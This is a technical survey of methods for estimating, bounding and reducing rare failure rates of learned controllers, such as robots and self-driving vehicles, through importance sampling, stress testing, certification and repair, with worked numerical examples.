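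One way to judge this is to measure shifts between known settings. In the toy example, the change in weather from Palo Alto to Seattle has a divergence of 0.56. The full divergence between the cities is at least this large, because including more variables, such as traffic, cannot lower it. For a normally distributed quantity with a fixed spread, a divergence of 0.1 corresponds to moving the mean by 0.45 standard deviations. A formula in the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) implies that this is the worst shift of that size when the cost rises in proportion to the quantity.

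### Shifts in named physical quantities

Assessors can also decide which quantities may change, such as the share of wet roads or the mean speed of an obstacle, and by how much. They can justify these limits with weather records, traffic counts or factory specifications. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) expresses such shifts as changes in a distribution's parameters. For a yes-or-no variable, the parameter is the log-odds, ln(share / (1 − share)).

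In Palo Alto, where 5% of roads are wet, raising the log-odds of a wet road by 2 makes 28% of roads wet and increases the toy controller's failure rate from 1.95% to 6.3%. Lowering the log-odds by 2 reduces the failure rate to 1.1%, so the worst case within these limits is 6.3%.

Checking both ends is enough here because the failure rate rises steadily with the share of wet roads. With a quantity such as the mean speed of an obstacle, the rate could peak somewhere in between, so testers have to check the values between the limits too. With dozens of quantities, the search becomes difficult, so Thams and colleagues approximate the failure rate for small shifts:

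new rate ≈ old rate + slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ²

Here δ is the change in the parameter. Testers can estimate the slope and curvature from old results, and with several parameters the same approach accounts for how they interact. In the example above, the approximation gives 5.4% instead of 6.3%, so the error is already noticeable at a log-odds change of 2.

The researchers applied the method to a classifier that judged gender from computer-generated faces, with 31 parameters for attributes such as baldness and lipstick. In a typical case, the worst shift it found reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%. None of 400 random shifts of the same size did as much damage, which again shows that the direction of a shift matters.

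They also searched for the worst shift by reweighting individual test cases. Accuracy under the shifts found this way was 88.9% on average, but the reweighted estimate was only 82.1%. Searching for the highest estimated failure rate tends to pick shifts where random error makes the estimate too high. After finding a worst shift, testers should therefore run the controller in fresh scenarios drawn from it. *CORE-RL* (2026) tests controllers directly in this way, with 10,000 runs for each combination of controller and named environment change.

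A list of named quantities can omit the one that matters. O'Brien's robot failed its task only when obstacles moved at 0.80 inches per second or less, as they did in just 8% of the tests. An assessor who let only the goal vary would therefore find a task failure rate of at most about 8%, whichever goals they chose. If the obstacles were always that slow, the rate would be about 52%. Thams and colleagues warn that a worst case can be misleadingly optimistic if the chosen shifts omit important real-world changes.

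*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) looks for the group on which the model performs worst, among groups that make up a given share of the data. It lets only chosen variables shift and keeps the distribution of others fixed. The worst case can still be unrealistic. In an example by Thams and colleagues, a model diagnoses a disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. For any share below 27%, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

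### Are such worst cases plausible?

The robot's harm rate reaches 54.4% only if every harmful scenario becomes almost ten times as common, whatever its speed, start time and goal, and all the others become about half as common. No change of factory or season would alter the frequency of scenarios so exactly according to their outcome. An assessor might reasonably object that the 54.4% figure has little to do with safety in use.

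A result by Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, strengthens this objection. They studied a family of limits that includes KL divergence. They proved that, when each case counts only as right or wrong, ranking classifiers by worst-case error gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error, except where the worst-case error reaches 100%. The formula for a minimum share has the same property, since it contains only p and a. Hu and colleagues attribute their result partly to the range of permitted shifts, which they consider too wide.

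Suppose a second controller fails in 2% of runs on both wet and dry roads, while the toy controller fails in 1.95% overall but 20% on wet roads. If the assessor reweights individual runs by their outcome, the toy controller looks slightly better at every limit below 100%. In Seattle, however, the toy controller fails in 8.6% of runs, while the second still fails in 2%.

One defence of worst cases is that they show how much a safety record depends on the mix of scenarios that produced it, and aren't meant as forecasts. The robot's 5.47% comes from a uniform mix that the researchers chose, and a group containing 40% of the same tests has a rate of 13.7%. The National Academies similarly propose training systems to keep risk within tolerance over a range of scenario distributions, but warn that a single solution meant to be robust to every change may be so conservative that it performs poorly.

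The reply is more convincing when the assessor limits which variables can shift. If wet roads could make up as much as 60% of driving, the toy controller's worst failure rate would be 12.4%, and the second controller's would still be 2%. Only the toy controller's safety depends on the weather, and reweighting runs by outcome would have hidden this difference.

### Failures that the tests never contained

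With either a minimum share or a divergence limit, the calculation only reweights scenarios that testers have already run. If the controller never failed in those runs, the calculated worst-case failure rate is 0% under any limit, because every weighted average of zeros is zero. This holds even if the controller would fail as soon as it met a second obstacle.

Inside the tested range, a minimum share gives some protection against small hidden failure regions. If 100,000 random tests had found no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.003% at 95% confidence. That rate could grow to only 0.0075% with a minimum share of 0.4, but to about 12% with a divergence limit of 0.916, because the divergence limit allows very rare scenarios to become thousands of times as common.

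Neither limit covers scenarios that had no chance of appearing in the tests. O'Brien's conditions 3 and 4 include stationary obstacles, which had zero probability in the original tests. Both conditions therefore have infinite divergence from the tests, and no finite limit includes them.

Other measures of distance do allow probability to move to untested scenarios. For example, a limit on total variation distance lets the assessor move a fixed share of the probability to the worst possible scenario. If that share is 10%, the robot's harmful failure rate can rise to 15.5%. For a controller with no observed failures, the worst-case rate is 10% if the assessor assumes that the controller would fail in some untested scenario, and 0% otherwise. Testers can check that assumption only by running the controller in new scenarios.

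## Estimating real failure rates from failure-focused tests

O'Brien's robot failed in nearly 10% of its ordinary runs, so a broad test produced thousands of failures. A controller that is ready for use should fail far less often, and an ordinary test may find no failures. Failure-focused tests produce more failures, but importance weights can recover the ordinary failure rate from their results only if the tests could have drawn every scenario in which the controller can fail.

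### How much ordinary runs can show

The 95% limit of about 3/n that Bishop and Povyakalo use for n runs without a failure follows from a short calculation. If a controller fails in an ordinary run with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent runs without failing is (1 − p)^n. The limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, testers need 30,000 runs without a failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical car company that considers the harm of one at-fault accident greater than the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should deploy its car only if it has less than one at-fault accident per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident of that, the company would have to drive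 the car about 300 million miles without an at-fault accident.

Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than putting a limit on it. If a test produces about 100 failures, chance alone typically changes that number by about 10, the square root of 100. For rare failures,

relative error ≈ 1 / √(n × p)

A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. If the controller fails once in 10,000 runs, that means about 1,000,000 runs.

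### Correcting for the choice of scenarios

Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in the operating conditions and f(x) the probability that the controller fails in it. If testers draw scenarios from another distribution q, they can multiply and divide each term of the failure rate by q(x):

failure rate = Σ p(x) × f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight. The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from q, so testers can estimate it from their own runs:

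estimate = (sum of the weights of all failed runs) / (number of runs)

Statisticians call this importance sampling. If the earlier toy test has 1,000 runs, 90% of them on wet roads, correcting the results for Seattle gives each wet run a weight of 0.40/0.90, or 0.444, and each dry run a weight of 0.60/0.10, or 6. On average, 180 wet runs and one dry run fail, so the estimated failure rate is (180 × 0.444 + 1 × 6) / 1,000, or 8.6%. With no dry failures the estimate would be 8.0%, and with two it would be 9.2%, so a few heavily weighted runs can cause much of the error.

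If q(x) is above zero wherever both p(x) and f(x) are, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated tests equals the true rate. If the test can't draw some scenario in which the controller fails, the sum omits that scenario's term, no matter how many runs are added.

### A known failure region and the failures outside it

Suppose a controller has a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and testers know of a region that contains 1% of ordinary scenarios and 90% of the failures. The controller then fails in 0.9% of scenarios inside the region and in about 1 in 99,000 outside it.

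| How testers draw the scenarios | Runs needed for a 10% relative error | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From the ordinary conditions | About 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Half from the known region, half from the ordinary conditions | About 218,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Only from the known region | About 11,000 | 0.9 in 10,000 |

In the half-and-half mixture, each scenario in the region is 50.5 times as likely as in ordinary use, so its weight is about 0.02. Scenarios outside it are half as likely as before and have a weight of 2. For rare failures, the variance of one weighted outcome is approximately Σ p(x) × f(x) × weight(x), which here gives

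0.00009 × 0.02 + 0.00001 × 2 ≈ 0.0000218

Dividing this variance by the square of the permitted error, 0.00001, gives the number of runs needed, 218,000. About 92% of the variance comes from failures outside the region, though they make up only 10% of all failures.

Drawing only from the known region seems to need far fewer runs, but the estimate settles on a rate that is 10% too low. The results don't show this error, and the estimate becomes more consistent with every additional run. Testers could notice that the average importance weight is 0.01, when it should be about 1 for a test that can draw every ordinary scenario. From this they could tell that the test left out 99% of ordinary scenarios, but not whether the controller fails in any of them.

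### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

The example assumes that testers already know where most of the failures are. For a very reliable controller, they may not have seen enough failures to know. Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, studied controllers for a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing from varied starting poses. After fewer than 300,000 training runs, the median controller fell once in every 110,000 runs. Testing it for 300,000 runs, more than it was trained on, would still have had a 6.5% chance of finding no failure.

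A neural network can learn to predict which starting conditions lead to failure, but it needs many examples of failure. The researchers took these from the controller's training records, because its earlier versions had failed much more often. They left out the earliest stage of training, when the controller failed very often. The network learned to predict failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration in the controller's actions.

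To find a failure, a tester draws 10,000 random poses, runs the controller from the pose with the highest predicted failure probability, and repeats this until the humanoid falls. The researchers also tested a car in a racing simulator, where twelve numbers described the shape of the track and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. For the car, the tester picks from 1,000 random tracks.

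Estimating a failure rate requires a less aggressive choice, because the test must be able to draw every kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues show that the following distribution gives the smallest variance:

q(x) ∝ p(x) × √f(x)

If one scenario is 100 times as likely to end in failure as another that is equally common, testers should draw it ten times as often. In the example with the known region, this rule puts 23% of the runs inside the region and reduces the number needed from 218,000 to about 168,000. Without the square root, 90% of the runs would fall inside the region. Testers would then need about 1,000,000 runs, no fewer than with ordinary sampling, because each of the few failures outside the region would have a weight of about 10. The square root makes no difference if each scenario always ends the same way, since f(x) is then either 0 or 1.

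Testers draw a scenario from the ordinary conditions and keep it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. They don't run the controller in rejected scenarios, so rejections take almost no testing time. They weight each kept scenario in inverse proportion to the same square root.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, ordinary sampling (median) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
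| Runs to find a failure, with the predictor (median) | 5 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, ordinary sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The medians are for five controllers in each task. Finding a humanoid failure took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours.

Uesato and colleagues required estimates to be within a factor of three of the true failure rate in 95% of tests. They took the true rates from 5 million ordinary driving runs and 20 million humanoid runs. The accuracy standard is loose, since for a controller that fails once in 110,000 runs, it accepts any estimate between 1 in 330,000 and about 1 in 37,000. An ordinary test meets it once it is long enough to produce about five failures on average, compared with 100 for a relative error of 10%.

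The predictor reduced the testing needed to estimate the failure rate by factors of 14 and 34, much less than the median factors of 198 and 3,100 for finding a failure. The reduction is smaller because an estimate must also include failures that are harder to predict, while a search can stop at the first failure and return to the most obvious weakness every time.

Even a rough estimate can be enough to choose between controllers. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller from different stages of training. In ordinary testing, 36 of them never failed, which left no basis for choosing among those 36. Using tests guided by the predictor, the researchers picked a version that was more than three times as reliable. It was not the last version, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

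### Do other versions fail in related ways?

The method assumes that earlier versions of the controller fail in ways related to how the finished one fails, though they don't have to fail equally often. If every predicted probability is ten times too high, the square-root rule still gives the same distribution, because it depends only on the ratios between the probabilities.

A more serious problem arises if the finished controller fails in scenarios that the predictor rates as nearly safe. The estimate remains unbiased as long as the test can still draw those scenarios. But most tests of a practical length will miss them and give too low an estimate, while an occasional test will draw one, weight it very heavily and give too high an estimate. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method may then often underestimate the failure rate. They expect some protection because a predictor trained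 on weaker versions of the controller usually overestimates the danger.

Training can also change which failures remain. A simpler search reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. It found no failures for one of the five humanoid controllers, which had learned to handle all of those cases but still fell when started from other poses.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) check this more directly in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*. For each of three simulated tasks, they trained two failure predictors on other controllers and one on the controller under test. The table gives each predictor's average precision, which measures how well it ranks failures above successes. A perfect score is 1.

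| Task | Predictors trained on other controllers | Predictor trained on the tested controller |
|---|---|---|
| Catching prey as a group | 0.08 and 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Reaching landmarks without colliding | 0.12 and 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Walking on two legs | 0.18 and 0.12 | 0.21 |

Another controller's failures vary in value. In the walking task, one of the borrowed predictors was almost as good as the controller's own. In the landmark task, the borrowed predictors scored less than half as much, even though one of them came from a different version of the same agents.

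Testers can improve a borrowed predictor by retraining it as results come in. Yang and colleagues did this over 150,000 tests, drawing 20% of the scenarios from the ordinary conditions, and average precision in the landmark task rose from 0.12 to 0.59. In the prey task, final average precision was 0.156 with the ordinary scenarios and 0.127 without them, because tests chosen only by the predictor provide little data on failures it rates as unlikely.

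A second method, which blends three predictors, reached 0.54 in the landmark task after only 10,000 tests. However, one of the three had learned from the tested controller's own failures, and testers of a new controller wouldn't have such a predictor. These scores measure how well a predictor finds failures, not the accuracy of a failure rate based on it.

Uesato and colleagues suggest running an ordinary test alongside the guided one. If the ordinary test finds several failures, testers use its estimate. Otherwise, they use the weighted estimate from the guided test. Running both takes at most twice as much testing as the ordinary test alone.

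### Upper limits for weighted results

An assessor usually needs an upper limit on the failure rate as well as an estimate, and the usual formulas can be inaccurate when a few runs have large weights. In the half-and-half test of 218,000 runs, testers can expect only about one failure outside the known region, and about a third of such tests will have none. When there are none, the estimate is close to 0.9 in 10,000, and the standard formula, which is based on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve, gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.95 in 10,000, which is below the true rate.

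Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a limit that holds for any number of runs. They draw a share α of the scenarios from a suspected failure region and the rest from the ordinary conditions, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With a probability of at least 1 − β, the true failure rate is no higher than

estimate + √(2 × V × ln(2/β) / N) + 7 × ln(2/β) × W / (3 × (N − 1))

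N is the number of runs, V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, and W is the largest possible weight. The last term allows for failures that the test missed by chance. It depends on W because a missed failure could have had that weight.

The next table shows the drawback of this protection by comparing 95% upper limits for the example, assuming each test produces a typical number of failures.

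| Test of 218,000 runs | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, exact binomial limit | 1.4 in 10,000 |
| Half-and-half mixture, Dietrich's formula | 2.1 in 10,000 |
| Half-and-half mixture, separate binomial limits inside and outside the region | 1.5 in 10,000 |

The mixture gives a more accurate estimate than ordinary sampling, but no better guarantee. Most of the uncertainty concerns scenarios outside the known region, and the mixture uses only half of its runs on them. In Dietrich's formula, the last term alone adds 0.8 in 10,000. That term matters less with more runs or a higher failure rate.

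Dietrich and colleagues used the formula to check sets of starting conditions that a simplified model had classified as safe. In one case, a car had to brake behind another. The simplified model assumed that the car could brake at 8 m/s², but the tests allowed only 3 m/s². The car collided from 0.845% of the supposedly safe starting conditions, mostly near the edge of the set. As the number of runs N grew, the gap between the upper limit and this rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for ordinary sampling.

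The improvement was smaller in absolute terms for a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, the upper limit on the failure rate at 99.9999% confidence was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for ordinary sampling and a true rate of about 1.37%. The suspected region missed some failures, so testing only there would have underestimated the rate. Both systems failed in about 1% of scenarios, so these experiments don't show how well the limit works for failures as rare as 1 in 10,000.

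One of Dietrich's co-authors works at the certification company DNV, whose *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* presents the result as a conditional guarantee. The guarantee requires a sufficiently realistic simulator or physical test and applies only to the operating conditions that testers assumed.

### Finding collisions in a commercial truck

Some methods are designed to produce failures without estimating how often they occur. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests two such methods on driving software from Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. In simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of a truck on a highway, and random noise shifts where the truck perceives that vehicle to be. The truck's planner uses rules and optimisation, and the researchers treat it as a black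 box.

In adaptive stress testing, a second learning program chooses the noise at each moment. It receives a higher reward for more probable noise and a penalty if the run ends without a collision. The penalty grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles, so the program gets feedback on how close it came even when there is no collision. Diffusion-based sampling instead trains a generative model on the noise patterns that brought the vehicles closest together, generates new patterns and repeats the process. The goal is to sample failures in the proportions in which they would naturally occur.

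| Method | Runs in the final test | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Only the first row gives direct evidence of the failure rate. With no collisions in 2,000 runs, the rate in this scenario is below about 0.15% at 95% confidence, if real sensor noise resembles the simulated noise. The 3.1% from diffusion-based sampling is about twenty times that limit, so it can't be the ordinary failure rate.

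To turn the other results into failure rates, the researchers would need the weight of every noise sequence. Each weight is a product over all the moments of a run, so small differences at each moment can multiply into an enormous one. Even a perfect sample of failures wouldn't give the failure rate, because it shows which failures are common but not how often the truck fails.

Warner and colleagues also found that adaptive stress testing kept producing similar failures. Its noise sequences had an average log-probability of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for diffusion-based sampling. This suggests that its collisions needed much less probable noise, although log-probability also depends on how long each run lasted. The researchers judged that the truck could have braked to avoid five of the nine collisions that diffusion-based sampling found.

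The comparison leaves out the runs used for preparation. Each of the two methods used 1,000 training runs before its final test, and the researchers also tried 15 configurations of adaptive stress testing for 300 runs each. In total, adaptive stress testing used more runs than ordinary sampling, though it also found hundreds of collisions where ordinary sampling found none. All the results come from one basic scenario, and the researchers did not compare the simulation with a real truck. They treated their noise model as the largest error that a sensor specification would allow, not as a measurement of real sensors.

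*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive stress testing to a ship's collision-avoidance system. A learning program steers several other ships towards it and needs a record of earlier observations because it has access to only part of the simulation. The paper describes a system as safe if a limited search finds no failure or if the system's estimated failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. These are very different standards, since a search may find nothing because the system is reliable, because the search is poor, or because it stopped too early. A search that finds nothing also doesn't give an upper limit on the failure rate unless testers know how likely it was to find each kind of failure.

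### Certificates for nine settings

Ordinary sampling is practical when the acceptable failure rate is fairly high. *CORE-RL* uses it to certify learned controllers that a buyer can run but not inspect. One set of tests combined three levels of observation noise with three levels of action noise, with 10,000 runs in each of the nine settings. A run counts as a failure if the controller exceeds a safety budget or doesn't complete the task, so the result combines harmful failures and task failures.

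For each setting, *CORE-RL* calculates an exact upper limit on the failure rate and issues a certificate if the limit is at most 5%. To aim for 90% confidence that all nine limits are correct at once, it divides the permitted 10% chance of error by nine, so each limit needs 98.9% confidence.

Results close to the threshold can be misleading. The table shows one controller for a simulated car, without noise in its observations.

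| Noise in the car's actions | Observed failure rate | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60% | 5.10% | Fail |
| 5% | 4.44% | 4.93% | Pass |
| 10% | 4.35% | 4.84% | Pass |

Each observed rate has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the differences. They don't show that noise makes the car safer. The first result depends on the correction for nine settings. Without it, the upper limit would be about 4.9% and the controller would pass.

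Observation noise had a much larger effect. With 5% observation noise and no action noise, the same controller failed in 74% of runs. The certificates cover only the nine settings tested, so a buyer wouldn't know how much observation noise between 0% and 5% the car could tolerate.

*CORE-RL* also lists how many runs testers need to certify a single setting at 90% confidence: 45 if none fails, 77 if one fails and 2,275 if 100 fail. It suggests starting with a small test and adding runs while a certificate still seems possible. But testers who check the result repeatedly can't use these figures unchanged. A controller that fails in exactly 5% of runs has a 9.9% chance of passing after 45 runs. If testers check again at 77 runs when it doesn't pass at 45, its overall chance of passing rises to 14.5%.

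Ordinary sampling again requires many runs if the threshold is much lower. To certify a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for all nine settings, testers would need about 45,000 failure-free runs per setting, or 405,000 in total.

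## Repairing the controller and testing it again

After testers find a failure region, engineers can forbid operation under those conditions, add an external safety function, or retrain the controller. Each of these repairs changes the system, so some of the old test results no longer apply. A narrow rule outside the controller can leave most of the results valid, while retraining can change the outcome of any scenario.

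### Forbidding, guarding and retraining

The quickest response is usually to stop the controller from operating in the dangerous conditions, and Waymo did this twice in 2026. According to a recall notice from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo's software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. The company restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix. According to another NHTSA notice, its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, so Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps.

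A ban can rely only on what the operator knows in advance, so it often covers more than the failure region. Waymo's problem was closed construction zones, but its software could not yet reliably detect them, so the restriction applied to freeways.

The operator of O'Brien's robot knows the goal before each run and could refuse every goal of 38.47 inches or more. That would prevent all the observed collisions, but it would also rule out 23% of scenarios, about three quarters of which ended without harm. If a refusal counts as a task failure, the success rate would fall from 90.35% to between 73% and 75%. Counting only the permitted runs would give 95% to 97%, so the success rate is a poor measure of a ban unless it includes the refused runs.

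A safety function is a separate mechanism that acts when a system reaches a hazardous condition. O'Brien's thesis gives the example of a relief valve in a chemical plant, which lets material escape when the pressure is too high. For a neural network, a safety function can be a few lines of ordinary code that change the network's inputs or reject its outputs, while leaving its parameters the same.

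Retraining can remove the cause of a failure, but it changes parameters that the controller uses everywhere. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026) point out in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* that retraining shifts every trajectory a little and gives engineers no list of what changed. Engineers therefore have to repeat every test that depends on the controller.

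Some repairs fall between these options. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, note that blocking the last dangerous action can come too late, for example when a car is already going too fast to brake before an obstacle. Their method calculates which states the system could reach. If any are unsafe, it works backwards to a step where another action would have avoided them, and changes the controller's action only in the relevant cells of the state space. It then repeats the calculation from the earliest step that the change affects, because a different action can lead to different states. The method needs a mathematical model of the system and a controller that assigns one fixed action to each cell, which an ordinary neural network doesn't do.

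### Capping the robot's goal

O'Brien and colleagues built a safety function from the lowest goal at which they had seen a collision, 38.47 inches. They subtracted a margin of 0.5 inches and never showed the network a goal above 37.97 inches. The robot still had to reach its true goal to succeed. They then ran 100,000 new scenarios, drawn uniformly as before.

| | Without the cap | With the cap |
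|---|---|---|
| Success | 90.35% | 95.19% |
| Task failure | 4.18% | 4.81% |
| Harmful failure | 5.47% | 0.007% |

Capping the goal at 37.97 inches worked because the robot then usually waited for the obstacle to pass. With a more distant goal, the network often sent the robot forward too soon. Once the obstacle had passed, the robot moved as far forward as it could, because the controller keeps moving it until the 100 seconds are up. If the true goal was 45 inches, the robot passed the capped goal and usually reached the true one.

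The rise in success depended on a quirk of the controller, which didn't stop after reaching its displayed goal. The robot moves in steps of 5 inches, so stopping then would have left it at 40 inches. It would have failed whenever the true goal was further away, which is the case in 20% of scenarios. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised by the rise, and they don't expect safety functions to raise success in general.

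The cap also raised task failures by 0.63 percentage points, nearly seven times the standard error of the difference, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The cap has no effect when the goal is closer than 37.97 inches, except perhaps through sensor noise near that limit. The extra failures must therefore come from the 24% of scenarios with more distant goals, where they amount to about 2.6% of runs. The robot probably waited too long for slow obstacles in these cases.

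The cap could not fix the original task failures, which also came from waiting too long. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving the network a clock, which might help with both kinds of failure. That would mean retraining the network and mapping its failures again.

O'Brien's thesis also tests a safety function for image classifiers. The function groups images by how the network represents them internally, and rejects a new image if the network misclassified more than half of the test images in the same group. This improved the score in only 5 of 15 combinations of network and dataset, mostly where the classifier made many mistakes. It did not help with two animal classifiers that failed on at least 15% of images, because most of their failures involved images outside the tested range.

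### The seven remaining collisions

A rate of 0.007% in 100,000 runs means seven collisions. The paper reports a reduction by a factor of 700, and dividing the two rates gives about 780. But with seven events, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 2.8 to 14.4, so the true reduction lies roughly between 380-fold and 1,950-fold, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

The average also doesn't show where the collisions happened. According to O'Brien's thesis, they occurred where the goal and the obstacle's speed reached their maximum values. The published results don't give the size of this region. If all seven collisions happened at speeds above 9 inches per second and goals above 45 inches, a region with about 1,000 runs (1% of the scenarios), the collision rate there would be 0.7%, a hundred times the average. A factory with only obstacles that fast and goals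 that distant would have this higher rate.

The dangerous region may be larger than this corner. With the cap in place, the network receives the same number for every true goal above 37.97 inches, so it can't behave differently at 40 inches than at 50. If the obstacle's speed and start time are the same, the risk of a collision should be the same too. With only seven collisions, chance could explain why they fell near the maximum goal. Testers should therefore check all the distant goals at high speeds, a region that makes up 2.4% of scenarios. The seven collisions give an average rate of 0.29% over that region.

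O'Brien and colleagues reported results with the cap only for the original uniform conditions, not for the four other sets of conditions they had built to test their predictions.

### Does retraining on failures cause new ones?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 offer evidence that repair can both help and harm a controller. The clearest evidence of harm comes from Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *FailPoint-X*. They recorded the failures of one vision-language-action model on simulated tasks, such as putting a book in a desk caddy. A person then took control from around the moment each failure began and finished the task. The researchers trained three copies of the model for the same number of updates: one on 2,320 of these recoveries, one on the model's old demonstrations and one on an equal mixture of the two.

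They tested every version starting from failures they had kept out of training and from the normal start of each task. The recovery figures below cover the three easiest of the five difficulty levels.

| Extra training | Recovery from held-out failures | Success from normal starts | Success from normal starts, stricter time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% | 33.6% |
| Old demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
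| Recoveries | 51.9% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Half of each | 45.3% | 27.5% | 2.7% |

Training on recoveries more than doubled the recovery rate but cut success from normal starts by about two thirds. Extra training alone can't explain the loss, because extra training on old demonstrations didn't cause it. Part of the loss comes from slowness, since the model learned from a person who moved the arm more slowly than in the original demonstrations. Of its 61 successes from normal starts, 59 came after the stricter time limit. Mixing in old demonstrations helped much less under that limit. The study covers one model with one training run per method, so the size of the effect could differ with other models or training runs.

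Adding failed runs to the training data doesn't necessarily teach a controller to recover. *LEAF* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers labelled each run as a success or a failure during training, then ran the controller with the success label. This did not improve recovery in the configurations they tried.

Several driving studies found no such trade-off. *Adv-BMT* (2025) reports that adding generated collision scenarios to 500 real ones improved driving in both ordinary and adversarial tests. In *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026), agents trained on generated near-crashes did not get worse on 200 held-out ordinary scenarios. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) gradually increased the difficulty during training. Its agent completed 77% of the route in ordinary traffic, compared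 with 67% for an agent trained by an earlier adversarial method. Their collision rates were too close to distinguish (0.16 and 0.18, each with an uncertainty of 0.05). Because both agents were trained on hard scenarios, this comparison does not show an advantage over ordinary training.

The mix of training data may explain much of the disagreement. *Adv-BMT* kept real scenarios in the training set, while the worst result in *FailPoint-X* came from training on recoveries alone. The driving agents also learned from the results of their own actions rather than by imitating a slow human operator. Difficulty matters too, and *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) warns that scenarios that are too hard give the controller no useful signal about how to improve and can make it collapse into overly cautious driving. That would reduce harmful failures but increase task failures.

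Engineers can also reject any repair that makes the controller fail where it used to succeed. In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and Sokolsky (2023) build this condition into the search for a repair, which protects starting states the controller already handles. Li, Liu and Zhao leave the original controller unchanged and add recovery skills that take over when a simulated humanoid is losing its balance. They accept a new skill only if the combined controller reproduces every protected successful run exactly.

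Two rounds of this procedure on each of four test series raised the number of withheld pushes that the humanoid survived from 60 to 122 out of 192, without losing any of the original successes. Without the protection, the total rose to 144, but the humanoid failed 11 pushes that the protected version had survived, and eight of the 83 runs that had been protected no longer finished. Protection therefore reduced the overall gain, and it guarantees only the recorded runs. The procedure could also miss damage it had caused elsewhere. It looked for new skills only in scenarios where both the original and the current controller failed, so it could never target a failure that a new skill had caused in a scenario the original handled.

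### Repairing against the same failures

Teams often save the failures they find and rerun them after every repair. This is a good way to check that old bugs have not returned, but the controller's score on these cases tends to improve faster than its overall performance.

Suppose a controller fails in 5% of all scenarios. Each repair fixes 60% of the saved failures that remain, but only 30% of failures in general, because some changes fit the saved cases too closely. Each repair also causes new failures in 0.5% of all scenarios.

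| Repairs | Saved failures fixed | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 60% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 84% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 94% | 2.8% |

Judging by the score, the failures have almost disappeared after three repairs, but the true failure rate has fallen by only 44%. The saved set contains only scenarios in which the old controller failed, so testing on it can't reveal new failures. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes the same problem in training a coding agent. The agent lost about ten points between two checkpoints on tasks it no longer practised, but the training score covered only the tasks still in use.

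Luck can raise the score as well. If a scenario's outcome varies between runs, the old controller will pass some of the saved failure cases on a second run without any repair. In *FailPoint-X*, the unchanged model recovered from 22.2% of its own failures when the researchers restarted it. Testers should therefore rerun the old controller on the saved cases and compare the repaired one against it. Picking the best of several repairs also inflates the score. If engineers try 20 repairs that each fix half of all failures, the best-scoring one will fix about 59 out of 100 saved failures by chance.

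Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, warn that saved failures become outdated after a repair and can make engineers overconfident. Their method alternates between repairing the controller and searching for failures of the repaired version. It also samples varied failures, because a controller repaired mostly on one kind overfits to it. They measured the results on 1,000 new random scenarios. On a small real car, the repaired controller was five times safer in 20 random scenarios, though the exact factor is uncertain with so few trials.

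### A retest in four parts

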